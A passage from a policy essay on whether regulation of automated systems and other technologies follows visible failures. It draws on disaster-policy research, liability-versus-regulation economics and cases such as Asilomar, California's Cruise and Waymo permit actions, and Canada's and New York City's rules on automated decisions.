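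Poliquin expects gun control campaigners to take more advantage of such moments than before. He told UCLA Anderson Review that they are now better organised and will have specific policies ready whenever the subject is in the news. Their opponents have also organised, and more than 400 cities and towns have passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

### Why oil spills changed the law more than hurricanes did

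Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters change policy and others don't. He measured how much attention they received in the news and in congressional hearings, and examined who tried to use that attention and for what. The amount of damage explained only part of the difference, and it also mattered whether an organised group was ready to argue about a disaster's causes.

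The *Exxon Valdez* spill had nearly every feature that helps campaigners. About 11 million gallons of oil spilled on the coast of Alaska, nobody could dispute whose oil it was, and television showed the results every night. Eisner (2014) quotes a lawyer who called it the "Pearl Harbor" of the American environmental movement. Environmental groups were already organised, and the policy ideas were ready because Congress had applied a liability rule to oil spills years earlier and copied it into the 1980 law on toxic waste.

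Both houses of Congress passed oil spill bills within eight months of the *Exxon Valdez* spill. According to *1990*, a history by Alyeska, the operator of the Alaskan oil pipeline, reconciling the bills took another nine months, during which other spills kept up the pressure. Kurtz (2004), in *Coastal Oil Pollution*, warns against attributing the law to the *Exxon Valdez* alone. The law's main provisions had been stalled for decades in a few industry-friendly congressional subcommittees, until the spill, together with slower political changes, got them out.

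Hurricanes often do more damage than oil spills, but there is no one obvious to blame for them and no popular movement against them. After a storm, Congress mostly sends money. Birkland shows in *Lessons of Disaster* that a 1988 law let communities get federal money for reducing future damage only after they had had a disaster. Between 1988 and mid-1996, this spending was less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. After the Midwestern floods of 1993, Congress increased the money but still released it only after a disaster, although experts had lobbied for a programme that would act earlier.

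Earthquakes fall somewhere in between. No mass movement campaigns about them either, but seismologists and engineers are persistent advocates. In 1977 Congress set up a research programme on predicting earthquakes and reducing their damage, partly because of the Alaskan earthquake of 1964 and the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. However, few states outside California did much with the results.

In 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled. The government split up the agency that regulated offshore drilling and tightened its rules, but Congress passed no safety law comparable to the one it passed in 1990, after the smaller spill. Balleisen asks whether the changes were largely cosmetic. They may not have been, because the 1990 law was already in place and the government had less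 need for a new one.

DeLeo and colleagues point out that a new law after a disaster isn't proof that anyone has learned anything, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes. Politicians may also fix the wrong thing. Carrigan and Coglianese argue that critics and lawmakers typically turn to regulation first after a national disaster, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of their work, *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*. Some of the cases counted in the top-left cell may therefore be weaker than they look.

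### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor released very little radiation and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas twelve days earlier.

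With little visible damage and an already polarised debate, the Three Mile Island accident led to less legislation than the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But counting laws understates its effect on oversight, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to change its own rules, and it overhauled operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the industry also created an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance.

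The accident led to studies and voluntary reviews abroad, but no treaty. After the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, fallout drifted across Europe, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, before Moscow had admitted anything. This time, governments negotiated two binding conventions within five months, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping countries respond to one. They could act this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

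In 1974 two chemists suggested that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. By then the United Nations had done preparatory work for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell. Countries have since phased out 98% of the substances the treaty covers, compared with 1990. The hole was a discovery rather than an accident, and governments acted before most of the harm had occurred.

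COVID-19 did far more damage than any of these, but produced a weaker agreement. Governments negotiated for more than three years before adopting a pandemic treaty in 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, and the United States isn't taking part. The origin of the virus was disputed, unlike that of the Chernobyl fallout, and the dispute made it harder for China and the United States to cooperate.

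From these cases one can draw up five conditions for an international agreement after a warning:

- an international body that can already convene governments and draft rules
- a cause that nobody can seriously dispute
- harm that crosses borders
- political interests that happen to align
- a solution that is ready to use

Each of the five conditions is plausible, but four cases are a very small sample, and people choose them because they are famous. Five conditions can be made to fit almost any four outcomes, especially when the person judging whether a condition was met already knows the outcome. Fukushima is a useful check because it received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear, and the same agency was available, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. Governments may have seen less need for a treaty because they already had the two from 1986, but one can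 always find an explanation like that afterwards.

### Five conditions with some support

For domestic oversight the evidence is broader, and a somewhat different list holds up.

An existing reform proposal is the best-supported condition for a failure leading to oversight. Proposals existed before the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the 2003 blackout, the stock exchange failures of 2012 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many of the aviation security measures that followed the attacks had been under discussion since the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie. But most industries have a few reform plans at any time, so finding one after a reform is weaker evidence than it seems. A draft probably helps a government act quickly once it wants to, but does not make it want to act.

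Oversight also comes faster when a body with the power to act already exists. Stock market regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares about a month after the Flash Crash, while oversight of the grid required an act of Congress, which took years. But a body can leave its power unused, as NHTSA did for more than three years after the Tempe crash.

Clear attribution helped bring about oversight after Chernobyl and the second 737 MAX crash, but it is far from enough. By late 2019 the Australian government had admitted that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, and seven years later it was still working on a framework.

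A failure is more likely to lead to oversight if the public can identify with the victims or if the victims have influence of their own, as brokers do. School shootings and the television drama about Horizon both moved people who had ignored earlier evidence. This is hard to test because campaigners try to make victims sympathetic, and their skill is hard to separate from the victims' own appeal.

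The presence of organised advocates best explains Birkland's results. The gun laws complicate this explanation, because organisations that oppose restrictions also respond to shootings. The outcome seems to depend on which side is better organised while the public is paying attention.

The list leaves out the severity of the failure, though Balleisen's includes it. Severity must matter to some extent, since a failure that hurts nobody may never become visible. But among failures that do become visible, Nohrstedt and colleagues found no sign that worse disasters bring more reform, and the *Deepwater Horizon* case is consistent with this. Repetition may matter more. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, while experience that built up over several events did.

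### Where to start the clock

Someone who believes that oversight always follows disaster has a good reply to most counterexamples, which is that there is nearly always an earlier disaster. The market access rule, for example, came before Knight's loss, but the SEC gets its authority from a law that Congress passed in 1934, after the crash of 1929.

Whether oversight of medicines appears to follow a failure depends on the starting date. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, which killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of a drug's safety to the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, was still asking for better evidence when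 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected perhaps 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States.

The 1938 law was reactive for medicines as a whole, because Congress passed it only after a syrup caused a mass poisoning. It was already in force when thalidomide appeared, so for that drug it was advance oversight, and it worked. Balleisen counts both the syrup and thalidomide among the crises that led governments to require approval before sale, and Congress tightened the American law again in 1962.

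Tracing every rule back to a founding disaster makes it impossible to refute the claim that oversight follows failure, because modern governments have had so many failures that one can link almost any statute to an earlier disaster. Treating every new drug or software update as a new kind of thing is no better, because a regulator can then describe nearly all its work as oversight that came before any failure.

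How an overseer got its powers and whether it used them on a new system in time are better treated as separate questions. Overseers have often gained their powers because of disasters, but they can use them early without another disaster, as Kelsey and the SEC's market access rule show. An overseer may also fail to use its powers well. Black's *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* studies catastrophes that flaws in the regulatory system helped to cause, which is a fair description of the 737 MAX crashes.

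### How much one can claim

The best-supported claim, and the most modest, is that a visible failure puts its subject on the political agenda. The gun study measured this effect by comparing states that had a recent shooting with states that did not. Birkland found the effect in several kinds of disaster, though it varied greatly among them.

A failure probably also leads to reform more often when an organised group already has a proposal and a body has the power to carry it out. The evidence comes mostly from case studies, many of them about reforms that succeeded, so the size of the effect is unknown.

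It is less certain whether most binding oversight of automated systems has followed a visible failure. This is true of exchanges, power grids and automated driving if one counts only rules written for those systems. It is not true of brokers or airliners, and for welfare the answer depends on whether general courts count as oversight. Settling the question would require a list of automated systems not chosen for their failures, and a record of which of them came under oversight and when. AI incident databases aren't enough on their own because they leave out every system that hasn't visibly failed.

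The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a bad enough failure will bring good oversight. Most disasters in the 85-country study had no detectable effect on policy, and when mass shootings did change state gun laws, the changes mostly loosened restrictions.

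## When is it reasonable to wait for a failure?

Waiting for a failure is an unreliable way to get oversight, but it may sometimes be reasonable. Most automated systems never do much harm, and inspecting all of them would be expensive. Until something has gone wrong, inspectors can only guess what to look for. Operators that expect to pay for any damage also have their own reasons to be careful. These are reasonable arguments for leaving a new system alone until it hurts somebody, and economists have studied when they hold.

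### Liability after harm, regulation before it

The standard analysis is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), in which the legal economist Steven Shavell compared two ways to control the risk of accidents. Under liability, whoever causes harm has to compensate the victims, while under regulation an authority sets safety rules and enforces them whether or not anyone has been hurt. The prospect of a large bill should make an operator careful from the first day, so relying on liability isn't the same as doing nothing.

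Shavell's comparison depends on four factors:

- **Who knows the risk.** If the operator understands the danger better than officials do, it can choose sensible precautions, while a regulator may demand the wrong ones. This favours liability for most software.
- **Whether the operator can pay.** A company with £20 million can't lose more than £20 million, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss above that. This favours regulation.
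- **Whether victims would sue.** They may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. This favours regulation too.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts cost little until somebody is harmed, but inspectors have to examine safe operators as well. This favours liability.

Shavell (2012) later added that because courts examine conduct only after harm, they can do so in more detail than an inspector would.

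The earlier cases fit some of these factors better than others. Robodebt's victims rarely sued, for the reasons Shavell gives. Knight Capital fits less well, because it knew its own software and stood to lose its own money, yet its staff overlooked the warnings. Court cases can also be expensive, as the Post Office's settlement with the sub-postmasters showed. A government department can always pay damages, but it pays with taxpayers' money, so the threat of damages probably worries its officials less.

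Shavell thought the law broadly followed this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulating serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough by itself, and that using both is generally best.

Waiting for a failure before regulating may discourage innovation, though people often assume the opposite. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) explain why in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Courts make mistakes, so even a careful company can't be sure of avoiding a ruinous judgment, and it may decide not to enter the market. If an authority sets a clear safety standard beforehand, and meeting it reduces or removes liability, more companies may be willing to enter.

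### A worked comparison

Suppose a company uses a program to control the gates of a reservoir. Each year the program has a 5% chance of causing a flood, which would do £100 million of damage, so the expected damage is £5 million a year. An inspectorate would cost £1 million a year and halve the damage from any flood, perhaps by requiring a manual shut-off. But because nobody has yet seen such a flood, some of the inspectorate's rules would be mistaken, and these would cost the company another £2 million a year for no benefit. After the first flood, the inspectorate would know which rules to drop.

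Acting now costs £5.5 million a year: £1 million for the inspectorate, £2 million for the mistaken rules and £2.5 million for the remaining damage. Waiting costs £5 million a year. After the first flood, the yearly cost with oversight falls to £3.5 million because the mistaken rules are gone. The best policy is therefore to wait for the flood and then regulate, although many people would call that negligent when the flood came.

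In general, acting now beats waiting if

chance of failure × harm × share of harm prevented > cost of oversight + cost of badly fitted rules

With these figures the two sides are equal at a 6% yearly chance of a flood. Above that, it is better to act now.

Now suppose the company spends £1.5 million a year on maintenance, which cuts the chance of a flood from 10% to 5%. If the company would have to pay for all £100 million of damage, maintenance saves it £5 million a year in expected compensation, so it is worth doing. If the company has only £20 million, maintenance saves it £1 million a year, which is less than the work costs, so it will skip the work. The chance of a flood then rises to 10%, and waiting costs £10 million a year, compared with £8 million for acting now. If oversight came only after a flood, the victims would also go without at least £80 million in compensation.

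Finally, suppose the company can pay, but a flood would also wash mine waste into the local groundwater and ruin it permanently, at a cost of £20 million a year. At an interest rate of 4%, that loss is worth £500 million today, which brings the total harm to £600 million.

| | Company can pay | Company has only £20 million | Permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flood | 5% | 10% | 5% |
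| Harm | £100 million | £100 million | £600 million |
| Yearly cost of waiting | £5 million | £10 million | £30 million |
| Yearly cost of acting now | £5.5 million | £8 million | £18 million |
| Chance above which acting now is better | 6% | 6% | 1% |

Waiting is harder to justify when a failure would do permanent damage. Once a flood has ruined groundwater for good, better rules can't restore it. Irreversibility matters so much in arguments about advanced AI for the same reason. But rules can also be hard to reverse, and the case for waiting is stronger if mistaken ones would stay in force for decades.

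The sums are also correct only if good rules arrive as soon as the flood is over. New rules for the power grid, airliners and automated cars took two to four years. In the first version of the example, if an existing inspectorate could have corrected its rules at once, each year of delay after the flood costs £1.5 million, so a three-year delay would cancel the savings from nine years of waiting.

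A bigger difficulty is that nobody can tell a 5% risk from a 6% one in a system that has never failed. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. The average is 8%, so they should act now. If ten years then pass without a flood, the lower figure becomes much more plausible, the average falls to about 3.5%, and they could reasonably close the inspectorate. When the risk is this uncertain, it makes sense to start strict and relax later, which is the opposite of what governments usually do. But years without a reported failure are reassuring only if people would notice one, and with benefits software they may not.

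### Rules made in a crisis

Waiting is also less attractive if the rules that follow a failure are bad. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that they usually are, at least in finance. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she writes that Congress passes most major financial laws during a crisis, when legislators have to be seen to act but nobody yet understands what went wrong. As a result, she argues, they adopt proposals already written for a different problem. She calls this pattern an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*.

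One of her examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. It required auditors to check companies' internal financial controls. Congress had copied this requirement from a 1991 banking law without asking whether it suited small companies, and exempting the smallest ones took eight years. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, was 848 pages long and required regulators to write 400 rules. By its first anniversary, they had missed 104 deadlines.

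If Romano is right, a ready proposal helps a reform pass but may make it fit the problem poorly. In the reservoir example, rules that fit as badly as the early ones would cost more than they saved, even if adopted after the flood. Her argument therefore counts against regulating straight after a failure as well as regulating too early.

But another of Romano's examples shows that haste can't be the whole problem. Starting in 1998, central bankers spent six years on Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, with no crisis in their own banks. Romano argues that the Basel agreements still helped cause the 2008 crash by encouraging banks worldwide to hold the same mortgage investments. She blames politics among the negotiators and how quickly finance changes as firms react to each new rule. If experts with plenty of time also get such rules wrong, how easily a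 government can correct a rule may matter more than when it writes one.

Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law passed in a crisis would lapse after five or six years unless Congress re-enacted it. The law would also state how to judge whether it had worked. Regulators could also grant exemptions and try different rules on a small scale. In the late 1970s, 35 American state legislatures passed sunset laws for government agencies. The reviews led to some minor agencies being abolished and others improved, but by 1990 many states had tired of the time and expense. The CFTC, the futures regulator, also began with an expiry date, and Congress has kept renewing it. Romano acknowledges that the research on sunset reviews is limited and mostly qualitative.

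### What one disaster proves about a regulator

In *Oversight in Hindsight*, Coglianese and Carrigan (2012) examine the habit of judging a regulatory system by its disasters. They argue that only a ban can remove a risk completely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*. A public that wants oil has to accept some chance of a spill, so a disaster can happen even when regulation works as intended.

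Suppose an inspectorate oversees 200 dams, and the public has accepted a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of failure at each because greater safety would cost too much. The chance that at least one dam fails within ten years is about 86%, so we could learn very little about the inspectors from such a failure. A record without failures isn't much better evidence, since a single dam with a dangerous 5% yearly risk would still have a 60% chance of lasting ten years without failing.

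Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, uses "policy regret" to mean the sense, after a crisis, that decision-makers should have recognised the danger and done more about it. This regret tends to come with a strong urge for reform. The official who waited in the first reservoir example would face it too, despite having made the right choice.

Some regret is justified, though. Bennear cites Hurricane Katrina, after which investigators found that engineers had designed the New Orleans levees for "standard" hurricanes, not the most severe ones. A written comparison of costs and benefits can help separate such mistakes from bad luck, because it records what officials considered beforehand. American agencies have had to make one for every major rule since 1981. The regret is mostly hindsight if officials weighed the danger fairly, but the critics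 have a point if the analysis left it out.

### Why reformers use crises anyway

The law professor Jennifer Taub accepts that laws passed after a crisis often fit the problem badly, but thinks they are usually too weak. *Regulating in the Light* (Taub, 2014) also disputes that Congress was legislating without understanding the crisis in 2010. Banks had borrowed too much, relied on short-term loans and bought bad mortgage investments, and more than 100 books about the crisis had appeared by the time Dodd-Frank passed.

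Taub draws on John Coffee, another law professor, who argues that financial reform passes only after a collapse because the industry is better organised than the public the rest of the time. On that view, the alternative to a rushed law is often no law. An expiry date would make reformers "win twice", the second time after the public had lost interest. It would also be one-sided, applying to laws that add regulation but not to those that remove it. Romano replies that unions, pension funds and lawyers for investors are always organised, and that a public review is harder for an industry to control than an agency's technical rule-making.

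A law passed in a crisis may have been written before it, which gives reformers a good answer to the charge of haste. The oil spill law of 1990 and Regulation SCI were both largely ready years before the failures that led to their adoption. Both were also designed for the problem at hand, unlike the bank rule in Sarbanes-Oxley.

Instead of an expiry date, Taub proposes "sunlight hearings" every five or six years. The law would stay in force while Congress publicly compared its results with what was promised, and industry and public-interest groups would have equal representation. Taub worries that legislators would draft carelessly if they knew a law would expire.

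The two proposals differ most if Congress does nothing, because the law then expires under Romano's but stays in force under Taub's. Expiry may be tolerable in finance if Romano is right that both sides are well organised. It seems riskier in areas such as welfare software, where the people harmed may never have met. But a government can easily ignore a hearing, as Australia's did when senators recommended suspending Robodebt in 2017.

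### When attention fades

Both proposals try to deal with the issue-attention cycle, a five-stage pattern that the economist Anthony Downs named in 1972. In the first stage, a problem exists but the public takes little notice. In the second, an event causes alarm and enthusiasm for solving the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest declines. In the last, the issue gets only occasional attention, though more than it did at the start.

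Downs based this on his impressions of environmental politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 cases in which the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental policy, for instance, came in the 1970s and early 1980s. In the areas where they could compare the periods before and after a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterward.

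This is mildly encouraging for people who want a crisis to produce something permanent. New agencies have staff, budgets and clients, and they continue after press coverage ends. But a count of organisations can't show whether they still do their original job, and a system like the Consolidated Audit Trail can lose functions while staying in place.

The failure that prompts new rules also shapes them. Romano complains that financial regulation is aimed at the last problem. For example, regulators loosened the stock market's circuit breakers after these closed the market needlessly in 1997, and the breakers were then not triggered during the Flash Crash. Still, the same problem sometimes recurs, as it did with untrimmed trees in the blackouts of 1996 and 2003.

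### Which systems can wait?

Waiting is most reasonable when a system's failures would be small, quickly noticed and easy to fix. It is also more reasonable if victims could identify the operator and afford to sue, and if the operator could pay them. The case for waiting is stronger still when officials know much less than the operator and would find a mistaken rule hard to withdraw. A program that orders stock for a supermarket meets most of these conditions.

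Overseeing a system before it fails makes more sense when one failure could cost more than the operator owns or do permanent damage. It also makes more sense when the system can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices, or when the operator holds all the evidence. Automated debt collection meets the last two conditions, even though each wrong bill can be refunded.

Many systems have some features that favour waiting and others that favour acting early. A crash by an automated car is obvious and a large company can pay for it, but nobody can reverse a death. In such cases, a duty to keep records and report faults is cheaper than a full set of rules. It is also less likely to be badly fitted to the danger, because officials don't have to guess the danger in advance. At the reservoir, a duty that cost £200,000 a year and prevented only a tenth of the damage would be worth having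 if the yearly chance of a flood were above 2%.

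## Which controls were installed before a failure, and did they work?

Besides requiring fault reports, governments and scientists have tried to act before a failure through research guidelines, permits, council votes, risk questionnaires, compulsory audits and a general law on AI. None of these needed a local disaster to be adopted, though some supporters pointed to scandals elsewhere. The results differ widely. California took one company's driverless taxis off its streets 22 days after a crash. In New York City, nobody can say how many employers are breaking a hiring-software law that took effect in 2023.

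### The pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known precedent comes from biology. In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to combine genes from a monkey tumour virus with a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He described the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes his recollection that about eighty people argued about the hazards until midnight. Berg put off the experiment.

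This work caused concern partly because many of the people doing it were biochemists, who had less experience of managing biological risks than microbiologists did, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter in *Science* and other journals asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that they didn't already carry, and the other linked animal virus genes to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique, also signed, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The pause had no legal force, but researchers seem to have observed it.

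About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The participants agreed that researchers should plan containment as part of each experiment and match it to the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. *Trust in Science* describes the meeting as refining the pause and partly lifting it.

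The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and banned the riskiest experiments. Congress considered several bills and passed none, but NIH could enforce the guidelines without a law by withholding grants from anyone who broke them. The guidelines did not bind companies that did not rely on NIH money, such as Genentech, which Boyer co-founded that year, though most of these companies said they would comply anyway.

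The scientists had written the rules for their own research, and not everyone trusted them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, halted the riskier experiments in 1976 until a panel of residents had reviewed them. The panel accepted the research with extra safeguards, and in 1977 the city made the rules binding on companies too. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

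NIH used its main sanction after 1980, when Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval. He lost federal grants and his post as head of a division. By then NIH had relaxed many of the rules in its guidelines, because years of experiments had produced none of the feared harm. Nobody can tell how much of that safety was due to the rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the danger was exaggerated. But the pause lasted only seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, so it delayed little research even if Watson was right.

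### California's driverless-car permits

Google had been testing automated cars on Californian roads for three years before any state law dealt with them. The company backed a bill to make the cars clearly legal, and the governor signed it at Google's headquarters in September 2012. In return, the law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write safety rules. The first rules took effect in September 2014 and required each company to have a permit, a trained driver in each test car and $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover. Companies also had to report every collision and publish how often their drivers had to take over.

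California approved rules for cars with nobody at the wheel on 26 February 2018, three weeks before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. A state's permit requirement protects only its own roads, and a company that dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere, as Uber did when it moved its cars to Arizona.

A company could hold a permit while others still doubted that it was safe. In August 2023 a second state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and its rival Waymo expand their paid driverless rides in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

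On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to the suspension order by California DMV (2023), the car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. By the DMV's account, the video that state officials saw when they met Cruise the next day ended at the first stop. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October.

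The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, without needing a new law or a court order. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would continue in the meantime, and police could impound any car that violated it. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the cars' behaviour and misrepresentation of safety information among the grounds. Cruise could still test with a driver in the car. It never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

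A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the end. Nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed. Whichever account is right, the DMV depended on the company for its evidence and might have learned of the second movement much later if the other agency hadn't mentioned it.

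### Waymo and the freeway ban

In November 2026 the DMV acted even faster, and without an injury. On 5 November three self-driving Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

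The DMV based its freeway ban on near misses, which the federal crash-reporting order leaves out. The ban applied to both Waymo's public-service permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), but Waymo could still drive on city streets. Such a narrow restriction does less harm if the DMV turns out to have been too cautious, so a regulator that can impose one has less reason to hesitate than one that must choose between doing nothing and closing a business.

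The ban also had effects outside California. Waymo paused freeway driving in all five areas where it offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

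### Council votes on surveillance technology

Some American cities and counties require police to get permission before they buy surveillance equipment. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first such law. In 2015 its sheriff wanted a device that locates phones by imitating a mobile phone mast. The county dropped the purchase after the manufacturer refused its terms on disclosure, and in June 2016 it passed an ordinance that required elected supervisors' approval for all surveillance technology.

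Oakland's surveillance law also began with a purchase. In 2013 the city planned to use federal money to combine cameras, number-plate readers and gunshot sensors in one monitoring centre. Edward Snowden had just begun to reveal mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), and residents packed the council's meetings. In March 2014 the council restricted the centre to the port. It later set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission, and passed a surveillance ordinance in 2018. Most of Oakland's system did not exist yet, so it had not failed, but campaigners could point to the well-known NSA scandal.

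Under the ordinance, a department that wants a new tool must publish a draft policy and a report on its likely effects. The commission advises, and the council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including any harm to civil liberties. The department then reports every year on how it uses the tool, and residents can sue over violations.

Some councils have refused whole categories of technology. San Francisco and Oakland banned police facial recognition in 2019, and Oakland banned predictive policing software in 2021. Refusals of single purchases seem much rarer, and councils more often approve a tool with a stricter policy. A low refusal rate doesn't establish whether the votes are a formality, because police may not ask for equipment they expect the council to reject.

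The evidence on compliance is worse. In 2021 the chair of Oakland's commission sued the city, claiming that police had not produced the required reports on number-plate readers. San Francisco's police asked other forces to run at least five facial recognition searches for them after the ban. In March 2024 the city's voters approved a measure that lets police use a new technology for a year before they submit a policy for it. Voters were worried about crime and saw the rules as an obstacle; no failure of the ordinance had prompted the change.

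### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that already controlled how federal departments were run, issued Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as an internal rule, so it didn't need a vote in Parliament. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes the directive's purpose as keeping automated decisions compatible with principles that already bound officials, such as procedural fairness. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had a year to comply.

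Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers add up to a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards, it takes 15% off that score. The final score, as a share of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, each covering about a quarter of the scale.

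Suppose a department's program for assessing grant applications scores 56% on risk. That puts it at level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department has also promised enough safeguards, the score falls to 47.6% and the program drops to level II, where the software may decide alone. The reduction rewards good preparation, but it can also remove a human check from a system whose underlying risk is unchanged, based entirely on the department's own answers.

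Outsiders become involved at the higher levels. Systems at level II and above need a peer review by qualified experts. At level IV, a department also needs specific permission from the Treasury Board, according to the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* The Board can therefore refuse a system, but only if the department itself has rated it as very risky.

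The directive also exempts systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly changed them. The immigration department has maintained that Chinook, a tool its officers use to process visa applications in bulk, falls outside the directive because it doesn't recommend decisions. In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario listed 303 AI tools in the federal government, when departments had published only 18 assessments. Many of those tools make no decisions about people, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but an outsider can't work out by how much.

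The government has been candid about the directive's weaknesses in its reviews. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists problems with the explanations people receive, the peer reviews and the timing of publication. The government changed the directive in 2023, after that review. The original plan, in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), was a review every six months, so three reviews in four years was slower than intended, though still fast for a government rule. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, found that the federal police and the veterans' department were among those that had used the assessment.

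### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It did not follow a hiring scandal in the city, though Amazon had already dropped a CV-scanning tool that favoured men. Council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in 2020. The original version would have required vendors to test their software before selling it, and it covered age and disability. Vice's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms* reports that the council took no action on it for more than a year, then introduced a revised version on 9 November 2021 and passed it the next day. The revised version placed the duty on employers instead of vendors and covered only race, ethnicity and sex. Brookings' *Why New York City is cracking down on AI in hiring* notes that the bill passed by 38 votes to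 4 and became law without the mayor's signature.

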